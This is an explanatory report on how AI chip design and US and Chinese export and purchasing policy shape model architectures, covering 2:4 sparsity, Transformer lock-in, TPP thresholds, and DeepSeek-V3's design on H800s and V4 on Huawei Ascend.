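### NVIDIA's 2:4 sparsity

Large neural networks contain many weights close to zero, and removing them should save work. Google left support for this removal out of its first TPU to finish the chip sooner. NVIDIA added a limited form to the A100 in 2020, which requires at least two of every four neighbouring weights to be zero. The chip stores the other two, plus two bits each to record their positions, and uses those positions to pick the matching inputs. This halves the number of multiplications and doubles the rated speed from 312 to 624 trillion operations per second.

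With weights of 0.9, −0.1, 0.05 and −1.2 and inputs of 2, 5, 1 and 3, the full weighted sum is −2.25. If software keeps only the two weights largest in magnitude, 0.9 and −1.2, the sum is −1.8. One such error hardly matters, but a language model makes billions of them and usually needs further training to recover its accuracy.

The fixed pattern causes much of the damage. In 2023 researchers tested two leading pruning methods, SparseGPT and Wanda, on Meta's Llama 7B without retraining it. The model's perplexity (roughly the number of words its prediction is split between, so lower is better) rose from 5.7 to about 7.2 when the methods could remove any half of the weights, and to at least 11 when they had to follow the 2:4 pattern. Retraining helps a good deal. Neural Magic, an American software company, released a 2:4 version of Llama 3.1 8B in 2024 and reported that it kept about 98 per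 cent of the original's accuracy after 13 billion more tokens of training.

Few developers of large models have adopted 2:4 sparsity, in which two of every four weights are zero, because the gain is smaller than the rated speed suggests. It speeds up only the matrix multiplications with weights, not the calculation of attention scores or communication between chips. When memory bandwidth limits generation, it reduces the data fetched for every four 16-bit weights from 64 bits to 36, but a 4-bit format would reduce it to about 18 with less loss of accuracy. The pattern is also hard to maintain in training, because the weights change constantly and the backward pass uses the matrix with its rows and columns swapped, which usually breaks the groups of four. Mixture-of-experts models skip work more simply. Mixtral leaves out almost three-quarters of its weights for each token, and the multiplications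 inside the chosen experts are still dense.

Sparsity without a fixed pattern suits ordinary processors better. In 2019 researchers at Rice University used hashing, a fast lookup method, to find the few neurons that would respond to each input and skipped the rest. On a product-recommendation task, they trained a network 3.5 times as fast on a 44-core processor as on a V100 GPU. The method did not spread widely, and it depends on most neurons staying inactive, which is not true of every network.

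NVIDIA put 2:4 sparsity into every new data-centre GPU and advertised it for years, at no extra charge to developers. If a dominant supplier could change architectures simply by making an option available, 2:4 sparsity should have changed them.

### Chips that depart from the standard

Several companies have built accelerators with a different balance of arithmetic and memory. Cerebras's WSE-3, a processor the size of a silicon wafer, holds 44 GB of memory on the wafer and can read it at 21,000 TB per second. It can reach its rated peak of 125,000 trillion calculations per second with only about six calculations per byte read, compared with 295 for an H100. Its cores can also skip zeros in any pattern. These features would suit recurrent models, small batches and irregular sparsity, but Cerebras's main market has been running ordinary Transformers very quickly. In February 2026 OpenAI released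 GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller version of its programming model, on Cerebras hardware at more than 1,000 tokens per second.

Groq's chip has followed a similar course. It began as an alternative to the GPU, but NVIDIA licensed the technology and announced in March 2026 that racks of Groq processors would work alongside its own GPUs, taking over part of token generation for the same models.

Etched, a Californian start-up, took the opposite approach and designed a chip, Sohu, that runs only Transformers. The company argued in 2024 that only about 3 per cent of an H100's transistors do matrix multiplication, and that fixing the architecture in silicon would free the rest. It projected that eight Sohu chips would generate 500,000 tokens per second with a 70-billion-weight Llama model, about 20 times its figure for eight H100s. This projection probably exaggerates what specialisation can save,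 since many of the GPU's other transistors hold or move data that a Transformer also needs. Etched reportedly raised about $500 million in January 2026. Its chief executive had said that the company would fail if Transformers went away. Yazdanbakhsh describes a more likely danger, that new forms of attention or longer texts will make a chip designed for older Transformers out of date.

Neuromorphic chips are the most radical departure. They imitate nerve cells, which send a brief pulse, or spike, only after receiving enough signals. Memory sits next to each artificial neuron, and inactive neurons use little energy. In 2024 Intel delivered Hala Point, a system of 1,152 Loihi 2 chips with 1.15 billion artificial neurons, to Sandia National Laboratories. Such machines remain research tools. Spiking networks are harder to train than ordinary ones, and nobody has trained one that competes with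 the leading language models. IBM built a spiking chip, TrueNorth, in 2014. Its successor, NorthPole, still places memory beside the arithmetic circuits but does not use spikes. It runs conventional networks, including a language model with 3 billion weights.

Intel's researchers have also adapted a small language model that avoids matrix multiplication to Loihi 2, and reported that it used less energy than Transformers running on a small GPU. With only 370 million weights, the model does not yet rival large Transformers, but it is an early sign that different chips can make a different architecture attractive.

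### Alternatives on standard chips

The alternatives that have been used in large models all run on ordinary accelerators. Most are hybrids that replace some attention layers with linear attention, a method closely related to Mamba-2. Linear attention leaves out the softmax, so the chip can calculate Q(KᵀV) instead of (QKᵀ)V. For 100,000 tokens, with 128 numbers in each query, key and value, QKᵀ is a table with 10 billion entries, while KᵀV has 16,384. When the model generates text, the linear attention layers update this small table after each token instead of keeping a growing cache.

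Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, from September 2025, uses three linear-attention layers for every layer of full attention, and the much larger Qwen3.5 of February 2026 keeps this general design. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, used the same ratio in Kimi Linear. Only a quarter of the model's layers have a cache, so it needs up to 75 per cent less cache memory, and Moonshot reported up to six times the generation speed at a million tokens. Moonshot also trained a full-attention model on the same 1.4 trillion tokens and found that the hybrid scored higher.

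MiniMax, also Chinese, moved the other way. It used linear attention in seven of every eight layers of MiniMax-01 in January 2025 but returned to full attention for MiniMax-M2 that October. Its engineers said that the earlier design had become weaker at multi-step reasoning as the models grew, and that software for linear attention was immature, for example in reusing the results of a shared prompt. The software problem fits the hardware lottery well, while the reasoning problem concerns the quality of the architecture.

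Text diffusion has turned out to suit GPUs, although Yazdanbakhsh feared that specialised chips would marginalise it. In 2025 the American start-up Inception reported that its Mercury programming models generated more than 1,000 tokens per second on H100s. If a diffusion model revises 32 tokens in each pass, the chip uses each fetched weight 32 times, even for a single user. The advantage shrinks when a service has enough users to fill large batches, because arithmetic then limits speed and diffusion may need several passes over the same text. Mercury still uses a Transformer, so it differs from conventional language models more in the order in which it generates text than in its layers.

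### How strong is the lock-in?

*The Giant Hippocampus* (Seol, 2026) makes a strong case that the field is locked in to the Transformer. Seol argues that efficient matrix multiplication made the Transformer the easiest choice, and that researchers mistook this convenience for a discovery about intelligence. Developers now cut images into 196 square patches and treat them as words, although convolutional networks, whose structure suits images, could learn from less data. He does not count mixture-of-experts models as real variety, because their experts all have the same structure. Seol, an independent researcher, bases much of his argument on brain anatomy, where different regions have different structures. That makes specialised architectures plausible, but it does not show that they would do better than Transformers on the same tasks.

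Defenders of the Transformer reply that it also performs better when every architecture gets the same amount of computing. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the Transformer, seems to support them. On English–German translation, the large Transformer scored 28.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, and Google's earlier recurrent system scored 24.6. The paper lists the same amount of training computation for both, 2.3 × 10^19 calculations. A smaller Transformer scored 27.3 with a seventh of that computation.

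This comparison is less neutral than it looks because of how Vaswani and colleagues estimated the computation used in training. They multiplied training time, the number of GPUs and the speed each GPU can sustain. For the smaller model, twelve hours on eight P100s at 9.5 trillion calculations per second each gives 3.3 × 10^18 calculations. This method counts the time a recurrent network's GPUs spend waiting as if they were calculating, so part of the Transformer's advantage may be the fit with hardware that the defenders want to exclude.

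Later comparisons avoid much of this problem. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI compared Transformers with LSTMs of equal size. The two predicted the first words of a passage about equally well, but the LSTMs stopped improving after fewer than 100 tokens, while the Transformers continued to benefit from earlier text. A faster chip would not have removed that difference. It fits another reason Vaswani and colleagues gave for using attention, which is that it puts any two words one step apart, whereas a recurrent network must carry information through every word between them.

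A model does not need attention in every layer. In 2024 NVIDIA researchers trained models with 8 billion weights on the same 3.5 trillion tokens. A pure Mamba-2 model was worse than a Transformer at tasks such as copying an entry from a phone book, but a hybrid with only four attention layers beat the Transformer by an average of 2.65 points on 12 standard tests. If the hybrid is better and needs less computation on long texts, habit and existing software probably explain part of the Transformer's continued dominance. But these obstacles were small enough that several large developers built hybrids within about two years, without any new chips.

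The lock-in to large matrix multiplications is much stronger. Mamba's inventors had to give up some flexibility to use the matrix units, linear attention depends on the same units, and the chips that could support something else mostly run Transformers. This limits what a chipmaker or government could achieve by controlling standard accelerators. Making matrix multiplication slower or more expensive would hurt Transformers, hybrids and text diffusion alike. To favour one of them, a chip would have to be designed around the smaller differences between them, as Sohu is by supporting only the Transformer, and its buyers would lose the option of switching to a better architecture.

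## US export limits and the design of DeepSeek-V3

In October 2022 the United States began restricting sales of AI chips to China according to how fast they calculate and how fast they exchange data. NVIDIA designed slower versions for its Chinese customers, and DeepSeek used one of them, the H800, to train DeepSeek-V3. American developers were buying the full-speed H100 at the same time, so comparing their models with DeepSeek-V3 helps show whether the restrictions changed DeepSeek-V3's architecture or only how engineers ran it.

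### The October 2022 thresholds

The limits began with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that administers export controls. A company needed a licence to send a chip to China if the chip met two conditions. The first was that its links to other chips, excluding connections to memory, carried at least 600 GB per second, counting both directions. The second was that its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, was at least 4,800. Officials would refuse most applications.

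NVIDIA's A100 was just over the limit. It does 312 trillion 16-bit calculations per second (312 × 16 = 4,992), and its NVLink connections to other GPUs carry 600 GB per second. The rule covered only chips that crossed both thresholds, so NVIDIA could avoid it by lowering either number. It kept the calculation speed and reduced NVLink to 400 GB per second to make the A800. In 2023 it did the same to the H100, cutting NVLink from 900 to 400 GB per second to make the H800. With another 128 GB per second from its standard PCIe connection, the H800 has a total of 528, safely below the limit.

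Zhao and colleagues, the DeepSeek engineers who described the V3 hardware, note that NVIDIA also reduced the speed of the H800's 64-bit arithmetic, which mattered mainly to scientists. The H800 had the same matrix units and memory as the H100, so a developer whose model fitted on one chip would have noticed little difference.

### Total processing performance

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the threshold for links and gave the arithmetic measure a formal name, total processing performance (TPP):

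TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The formula doubles the count because chipmakers count the multiplication and the addition separately in their data sheets. If a chip supports several number formats, officials use the one that gives the highest TPP.

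The H100 does 989.5 trillion 16-bit calculations per second, or 494.75 trillion multiply-accumulates, so its TPP is

2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832

This TPP is 3.3 times the threshold of 4,800. The 8-bit format gives the same result because it doubles the speed but halves the bit length. The rule counts only dense matrices, so NVIDIA's higher figure for sparse ones does not apply. Because TPP multiplies speed by bit length, it stays roughly the same across number formats. It rises only if a shorter format brings a more than proportional gain in speed, as 4-bit arithmetic does on some of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips.

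### Performance density and the H20

If the threshold had applied to TPP alone, a company could have avoided it by selling several small chips in place of a large one. The 2023 rule therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes the change as a response to such workarounds. According to the trade publication Export Compliance Daily, the Bureau also wanted to cover chips that had fallen outside the 2022 limits but were still useful for training advanced AI.

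| TPP | Performance density | Treatment of data-centre chips |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | Strictest controls |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Strictest controls |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Controlled, with an exception for sales notified to the government |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | Controlled, with the same exception |

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832 and an area of 814 square millimetres, so its density is 15,832 ÷ 814 = 19.4. Dividing the design into four separate chips would reduce the TPP of each to 3,958 but leave the density at 19.4, so the strictest controls would still apply. The designer would have to divide it into ten chips to bring the TPP of each below 1,600. Buyers would then have to connect ten times as many chips, which would make large models slow and expensive to train.

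The new rule covered the A800 and H800 because they did arithmetic at full speed. NVIDIA responded with the H20, which uses the same large piece of silicon as the H100 but does only 148 trillion 16-bit calculations per second. Its TPP is 2,368, just under 2,400, and its density is 2.9, just under 3.2. Because link speed no longer counted under the rule, NVIDIA restored NVLink to 900 GB per second. It also gave the H20 96 GB of memory, compared with the H100's 80 GB, and higher memory bandwidth.

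| Chip | TPP | NVLink (GB per second) | Memory bandwidth (TB per second) | Calculations per byte needed to reach peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 | 156 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 | 156 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3.35 | 295 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3.35 | 295 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 | 37 |

The last column follows from the roofline rule. The H20 takes almost seven times as long as an H100 in training and in reading prompts, where arithmetic speed is the limit. It is faster than the H100 at generating text for one user, where memory bandwidth is the limit. It reads the weights of Llama 3 8B from memory in 4.0 milliseconds, compared with 4.8 for the H100.

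The H20 keeps this advantage when it serves many users at once. An H100 is full at 119 users with 4,096 tokens of context each, when the weights and KV caches take up about 80 GB. The H20 can read that data from memory in 20 milliseconds, compared with 24 for the H100. The arithmetic takes the H20 about 15 milliseconds at its peak speed, so memory is still the limit. An export rule meant to restrict advanced AI had led NVIDIA to make a chip that was poor for training but very good for serving models of this kind.

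### What TPP leaves out

The H20 illustrates a general objection to TPP. TPP describes GPUs fairly well as long as their arithmetic, memory and links improve together, but it can be badly misleading for a chip with a different balance of the three. Groq's processor does about 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 6,000, two and a half times the H20's. Yet a model with 70 billion weights needs hundreds of Groq chips, while two H20s can hold it at 16-bit precision. Groq's chips generate text faster for each user, but they are hardly better for training a large model.

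Unconventional chips are even harder to measure. The 2022 rule had a separate category for them, which named analogue circuits, optical processors and spiking units, and gave a method for counting their operations. Under the 2023 text, only multiply-accumulates count. A neuromorphic chip may just add a stored weight whenever a spike arrives, and it is unclear whether that addition should count. The measure also excludes any gain from skipping zeros, so a manufacturer could make a chip more useful for sparse models without raising its official performance.

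So far these gaps have had little practical effect, because no such chip rivals GPUs for training the largest models. If one did, the rule might give it an advantage in China unrelated to its quality. A more complete measure would be harder to apply. Companies had complained that only a few specialists could understand the 2022 rule, and although the Bureau of Industry and Security disagreed, it simplified the calculations in response. An exporter can work out TPP from a data sheet in a minute, whereas tests on real models would leave room for argument over which models to use and how well to optimise the software.

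### Memory, the H200 and rented computing

Officials instead began to add limits on memory. In December 2024 the Bureau restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as a separate product, which made it harder for Chinese companies to build their own accelerators. The restriction did not cover HBM already packaged with a processor such as the H20. In April 2025 the government told NVIDIA it needed a licence to export the H20 and any other chip that matched the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth. NVIDIA took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use. A few months later the administration began granting licences for the H20.

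In December 2025 President Donald Trump agreed to let NVIDIA sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a full version chip with the same TPP as the H100. The following month the Bureau began to consider applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6.5 TB per second. AMD's MI325X also qualified. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which included testing in the United States, checks on buyers, and a cap on shipments at half the quantity sold to American customers. The chips also faced a 25 per cent tariff as they passed through the United States.

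Export approvals did not lead to large deliveries at first. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) describes congressional records showing that chip companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and that officials approved 879,868. None had shipped by May. NVIDIA then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to late October, but in November it announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not approved large-scale imports.

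Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre gives Chinese companies access to a total TPP of more than 12 million. The limit also covers linked data centres that share work and companies with Chinese parent companies (National Law Review, 2026). Data centres that already provide this much access have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies, and tightens the conditions for foundries.

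The threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 758 H100s, at 15,832 TPP each. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s had a total TPP of 32 million, so a company wanting to rent a similar cluster abroad would need a supplier with a licence. The law firm Holland & Knight writes in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) that the government interprets the rule to cover customers from other countries who train models for a Chinese company. Computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or content to users, is exempt if the parties file a report. This exemption favours one kind of AI because of its purpose rather than its architecture, and many recommender systems are themselves Transformers.

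Congress may make the limits harder for a president to relax. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI Overwatch Act by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. That version set one performance threshold for requiring a licence and a higher one for banning sales to countries of concern, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*. It would also let Congress block individual licences. By early December congressional leaders had agreed to add the measure to the annual defence bill, according to the Bloomberg journalist Eastland, but Congress had not yet passed it.

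Accounts of the revised text differ. Eastland reports a ban of at least 18 months on chips as powerful as NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, while *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a permanent ban on the most advanced chips. Both mention limits on remote access.

### How DeepSeek trained V3

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, more than a year after the H800 came under the stricter controls. The model is a mixture of experts with 671 billion weights, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. Training took about 250 billion calculations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its weights for every token. DeepSeek had 256 servers with eight GPUs each. GPUs in the same server communicated through NVLink, and those in different servers communicated through InfiniBand, a slower network.

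The reduced NVLink speed made tensor parallelism, a common training method, unattractive. In this method, several GPUs each hold part of every weight matrix and combine their partial results several times in each layer. Suppose eight GPUs process 4,096 tokens, and each token consists of 7,168 two-byte numbers, as in V3. Each GPU's partial results fill 59 megabytes, and with one common method of combining them, each GPU sends about 103 megabytes. Quoted NVLink speeds count both directions, so an H100 can send 450 GB per second and an H800 only 200. One exchange therefore takes at least 0.23 milliseconds on the H100 and 0.51 on the H800. Zhao and colleagues avoided tensor parallelism in training for this reason, although they sometimes used it to speed up replies.

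DeepSeek's engineers divided the model by placing different layers and different experts on different GPUs. The GPUs then had to send tokens to the right experts and return the results, which caused delays. To hide these delays, the software processed two small batches together, so that the GPUs sent the tokens of one batch while they calculated attention or ran the experts for the other. This kept the matrix units busier, but communication occupied up to 20 of the H800's 132 processor blocks, which could otherwise have done calculations.

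DeepSeek also restricted which experts a token could use. Each layer has 256 experts, plus one shared expert that processes every token. The engineers divided the 256 experts among eight servers, with 32 on each. Each token goes to eight of these experts, which can be on at most four servers. The software sends one copy of the token to each of those servers through InfiniBand, then distributes it to the right GPUs through NVLink, which is faster. Without the restriction, a token might need up to eight copies sent over InfiniBand. The restriction changes the architecture because it alters which combinations of experts the model can learn to use.

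### Latent attention and FP8

V3's form of attention reduces the KV cache. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and eight sets of keys and values per layer, with 128 numbers in each key or value. Its cache per token is therefore

2 × 126 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 516,096 bytes

V3 uses multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek had introduced in V2. A learned matrix compresses the information for all 128 attention heads into a single list of 512 numbers, and another 64 numbers record the token's position. Only these 576 numbers go into the cache:

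61 layers × 576 × 2 bytes = 70,272 bytes

The attention heads can use the compressed list directly, so the chip never has to store the full keys and values. For a text of 131,072 tokens, the cache takes 9.2 GB instead of the 67.6 GB that Llama would need. DeepSeek trains the compression together with the rest of the model, so training determines what information the compression keeps.

The engineers carried out most of V3's large matrix multiplications in FP8. To limit rounding errors, they used a separate scale for each group of 128 intermediate values and each 128-by-128 block of weights. The H800's matrix units also kept only 13 fraction bits when adding FP8 products. The chip had to move partial sums to its slower general-purpose circuits to apply the scales and add the results more precisely. Zhao and colleagues write that no earlier open model of this size had used FP8 in training.

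DeepSeek tested its techniques mainly on smaller models because repeating the full training run without each one would have cost too much. No version of V3 with ordinary attention, or without the limit on servers, exists for comparison.

### The bound on generation speed

Zhao and colleagues calculated how much the network restricts text generation. They assumed that each GPU holds one expert and processes 32 tokens at a time. A token contains about 7,000 numbers and goes to nine experts, including the shared one. The GPUs send each number in one byte and receive the result in two, so the two exchanges in a layer take

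(1 + 2) × 32 × 9 × 7,000 bytes ÷ 50 GB per second = 121 microseconds

The calculation doubles the time for each pair of exchanges because the GPUs alternate between two small batches. Over 61 layers, the total is 14.8 milliseconds per token, which limits each user to about 67 tokens per second. At 900 GB per second, each pair would take 6.7 microseconds, and the limit would rise to about 1,200 tokens per second.

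Both figures are theoretical because they assume full use of the network and no fixed delay, and they leave out calculations that take longer than the communication, as attention often does for long texts. An extra 10 microseconds for each pair of exchanges would cut the faster system to about 490 tokens per second, but the slower one only to about 63. In practice, V3 can also predict one extra token at each step and check it at the next. These predictions are correct 80 to 90 per cent of the time, which makes generation 1.8 times as fast.

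The figure of 67 is based on the 50 GB per second of an InfiniBand card, which servers with unrestricted H100s also use. The figure of 1,200 is based on NVIDIA's GB200 system, in which 72 GPUs share one NVLink network. Export rules kept that system out of China, but it was not widely available anywhere when DeepSeek trained V3. The gap between the two figures therefore does not measure the effect of the export limit.

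### What the export limit caused

Developers with unrestricted chips used most of V3's main features, and some of them did so first.

| Feature | Level of change | Use by developers with unrestricted chips |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Architecture | Mistral, in Mixtral, 2023 |
| FP8 training | Implementation | The American start-up Inflection, on 5,000 H100s, 2023 |
| Predicting several tokens at once | Architecture | Researchers at Meta, 2024 |
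| Latent attention | Architecture | Mistral, in Mistral Large 3, on about 3,000 H200s, 2025 |

DeepSeek introduced latent attention in V2, which it also trained on H800s, so the feature does not predate the chip. But latent attention saves memory, and the H800 had the same memory capacity and memory bandwidth as the H100. Mistral later adopted it too, which suggests that the memory savings are worth having on any GPU, but does not prove that someone else would have invented latent attention as soon.

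The limit on servers is weak evidence that the export rule changed the architecture, because the limit reduces traffic on InfiniBand, while the rule slowed NVLink. InfiniBand is about a quarter as fast as NVLink on an H800 and a ninth as fast on an H100, so developers with H100s had at least as much reason to reduce that traffic. The slower NVLink does not seem to have restricted the number of experts either. About four copies of a token can cross NVLink in the time one crosses InfiniBand, which would allow roughly 16 experts on four servers, and V3 uses eight. Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K2 model on H800s in 2025 with a design close to V3's, but left out the grouping of experts. The chip therefore did not force developers to adopt the server limit, though the limit suited DeepSeek's network.

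Avoiding tensor parallelism is an implementation change, and it has the clearest connection to the NVLink cut. Meta used tensor parallelism across the eight H100s in each server to train Llama 3.1 405B, but the two models differ in more than their hardware. DeepSeek had explained in its May 2024 report on V2 that the model could do without tensor parallelism partly because it used so few weights for each token. The slower links probably strengthened a choice that the mixture of experts had already made practical. Similarly, overlapping communication with calculation, also an implementation change, helps any large mixture of experts but helps more when the links are slow.

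A shortage of GPUs may have influenced the design more than slow links did. DeepSeek's network design could have connected 16,384 GPUs, but Zhao and colleagues say that "policy and regulatory constraints" held the cluster to just over 2,000. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 H100s. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not a lack of money. A developer short of chips has a strong reason to choose a model that needs little computation.

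Cost also gives developers a reason to make models efficient, so its influence is hard to separate from that of the export limits. DeepSeek-V3 took about 2.8 million GPU hours to train and Llama 3.1 405B took about 30.8 million, on similar amounts of text. Most of this elevenfold difference exists because V3 needs about a tenth as many calculations per token, a saving DeepSeek would also have made on H100s. The export limits probably made efficiency more urgent for DeepSeek, but there is no good evidence that they determined how the company achieved it.

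The H20 is a better test, because the 2023 rule changed its ratio of arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth. In latent attention, all 128 heads share one small cache, so the chip does about 242 calculations for each byte it reads. The H800 can do 295 calculations in the time it takes to read one byte, but the H20 can do only 37. Latent attention still saves memory on an H20, but arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. The attention in Llama 3.1 405B needs only 16 calculations per byte.

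StepFun, another Chinese developer, designed its Step-3 model with this problem in mind. It argued in 2025 that DeepSeek's form of attention needed too much arithmetic for chips weaker than the H800. Step-3 instead uses attention in which 64 heads share one set of keys and values, which needs about 64 calculations per byte at 16-bit precision. StepFun made this change to the architecture partly to suit chips like the H20, which NVIDIA would not have made without the export rules. But StepFun also wanted Step-3 to run well on the older A800 and on Huawei's processors, and attention that needs less arithmetic can save money on an H800 too.

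## China's purchasing rules and models built for domestic chips

While Washington limited what NVIDIA could sell to China, the Chinese government told buyers to choose Chinese chips. Huawei, which designs the Ascend accelerators, gains the most. Beijing is trying to guarantee customers for domestic chips, which Japan's Fifth Generation project never found for the unusual computers it funded. DeepSeek's V4 model supported Ascend from its release in April 2026, so it is a good place to look for an effect on AI architectures.

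### Advice, quotas and a draft plan

Most of what outsiders know about these measures comes from press reports. Xataka's *La trampa del 80%* traces them to October 2024, when officials advised AI companies to use Chinese chips where possible. About ten months later, the government required at least half the chips in state-owned data centres' servers to be Chinese. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that China's internet regulator had told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip NVIDIA had designed for China. That November, Reuters reported that new data centres with state funding could use only domestic AI chips, and that early-stage projects had to remove any foreign ones.

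The largest measure is still a draft. The Decoder's *Beijing's $295 billion AI buildout would require 80 percent domestic chips*, citing Bloomberg, reports that China's main planning agency wants to spend 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of data centres. State-owned companies such as China Mobile would run most of them, and domestic suppliers would provide at least 80 per cent of the technology, including AI chips. The plan averages $59 billion a year, about 8 per cent of what Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend in 2026, but excludes private spending by companies such as Alibaba and Tencent.

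The 80 per cent figure comes from a press report about a draft, and the published plans are vaguer. In October 2026 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council called for an integrated national computing network, according to Ginger River Review's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power*. In its plan for 2026–2030, the industry ministry asks for more adaptation to domestic chips, but City News Service's *China's Telecom Blueprint Pairs 6G Ambitions With AI Infrastructure Push* mentions no minimum share.

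The market has moved in the direction the government wanted. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, gives these estimates from the research firm TrendForce:

| Source of chips in China's AI servers | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign suppliers | 34% | 21% |
| Chinese chip suppliers | 46% | 56% |
| Chinese internet companies' own designs | 20% | 23% |

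American export limits would have reduced the foreign share even without Chinese rules. The stock of US-approved H200s in Hong Kong is better evidence that Beijing's policy had its own effect, because those chips reportedly lacked Chinese permission for large-scale import.

The main constraint on the policy is chip supply. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Huawei planned to ship about 750,000 units of one new model, the Ascend 950PR, in 2026, but even that would probably fall short of demand, according to *China Tech Firms Scramble for Huawei AI Chips after DeepSeek V4 Launch* (2026). Zhao Haijun, co-chief executive of SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes Huawei's chips, also warned that hastily built data centres could stand idle.

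### How Ascend differs from a GPU

An NVIDIA GPU consists of many similar processor blocks, each with its own matrix units and general-purpose circuits, and one program can direct both. Huawei's Ascend 950 instead has separate matrix cores and vector cores, which load and run their own code (Shan, Quilici and Chen, *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, 2026). To compute attention, for example, a matrix core multiplies the queries by the keys, a vector core calculates the softmax, and a matrix core multiplies the result by the values. The programmer has to divide the work so that neither kind of core waits long for the other.

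The chip also has small conventional processor cores for irregular tasks, such as dividing up the work of sparse attention, and a separate engine that handles communication so that the main cores are free to calculate. When DeepSeek trained V3, communication used some of the H800's processor blocks.

Huawei sells the Ascend 950 in two versions with different memory, a division that follows from the roofline rule. The cheaper 950PR is for reading prompts and recommender systems, while the 950DT has higher memory bandwidth for generating text and training.

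Programmers write software for Ascend chips with CANN, Huawei's counterpart to NVIDIA's CUDA. Huawei began releasing CANN as open source in August 2025. Programs written directly in CUDA do not run on Ascend, so programmers must write and tune a new version of each important kernel, which can be a lot of work for an unusual model. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the model's design would have needed hundreds of small operations, most of which DeepSeek merged into larger kernels. DeepSeek wrote these kernels in TileLang, a language that offers more control than ordinary AI frameworks but takes less effort than programming the chip by hand.

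AMD's experience with V4 gives an idea of how much software work it can take to run a model well on a given chip. On the day of release, V4-Pro generated only one or two tokens per second for each user on AMD's MI355X, because much of the model ran on slow generic code. AMD's engineers replaced that code and got the 4-bit weights working, and these software changes alone raised throughput on the same chip more than a hundredfold in 26 days.

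Moving a model to a domestic chip can also require converting its number format. Huawei's engineers converted DeepSeek's R1 model to 8-bit integers to run it on the older Ascend 910, which has no FP8 units. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the converted model's accuracy on 16 tests was comparable to that of DeepSeek's own service. The Ascend 950 supports FP8 and MXFP4, so newer models don't need this conversion.

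### Supernodes and the Unified Bus

Huawei compensates for slower individual chips by linking more of them into what it calls a supernode. CloudMatrix384 joins 384 Ascend 910 accelerators and 192 ordinary processors through a network called the Unified Bus, which lets any chip exchange data directly with any other. An H100 server links eight GPUs this way, and NVIDIA's GB200 system links 72.

The arrangement suits mixture-of-experts models, which may have to send a token to an expert on any chip. Zuo and colleagues spread R1's experts over 320 silicon dies, one per die. In their tests, each Ascend chip processed 6,688 prompt tokens per second. It generated 1,943 tokens per second when each user waited less than 50 milliseconds for each token, and 538 when the limit was 15 milliseconds.

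These results beat published figures for NVIDIA's H100 and H800 relative to the chips' rated arithmetic speed. But Huawei made the comparison and chose a measure that ignores electricity use. SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published Shan and colleagues' article, estimated in 2025 that CloudMatrix384 had about 1.7 times the 16-bit speed of a GB200 system but used almost four times the power.

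According to Zuo and colleagues, Huawei's initial design for the supernode came before mixture-of-experts models were common and was meant to speed up communication in large AI systems generally. Its good fit with DeepSeek's models is therefore partly luck, much as the first matrix units and the Transformer suited each other without a common plan.

### Inside DeepSeek-V4

V4 comes in two sizes. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion for each token, while V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. Both accept texts of up to a million tokens. DeepSeek kept the Transformer, the mixture of experts and V3's method of predicting an extra token, but replaced V3's latent attention with two new forms of attention that alternate through most layers.

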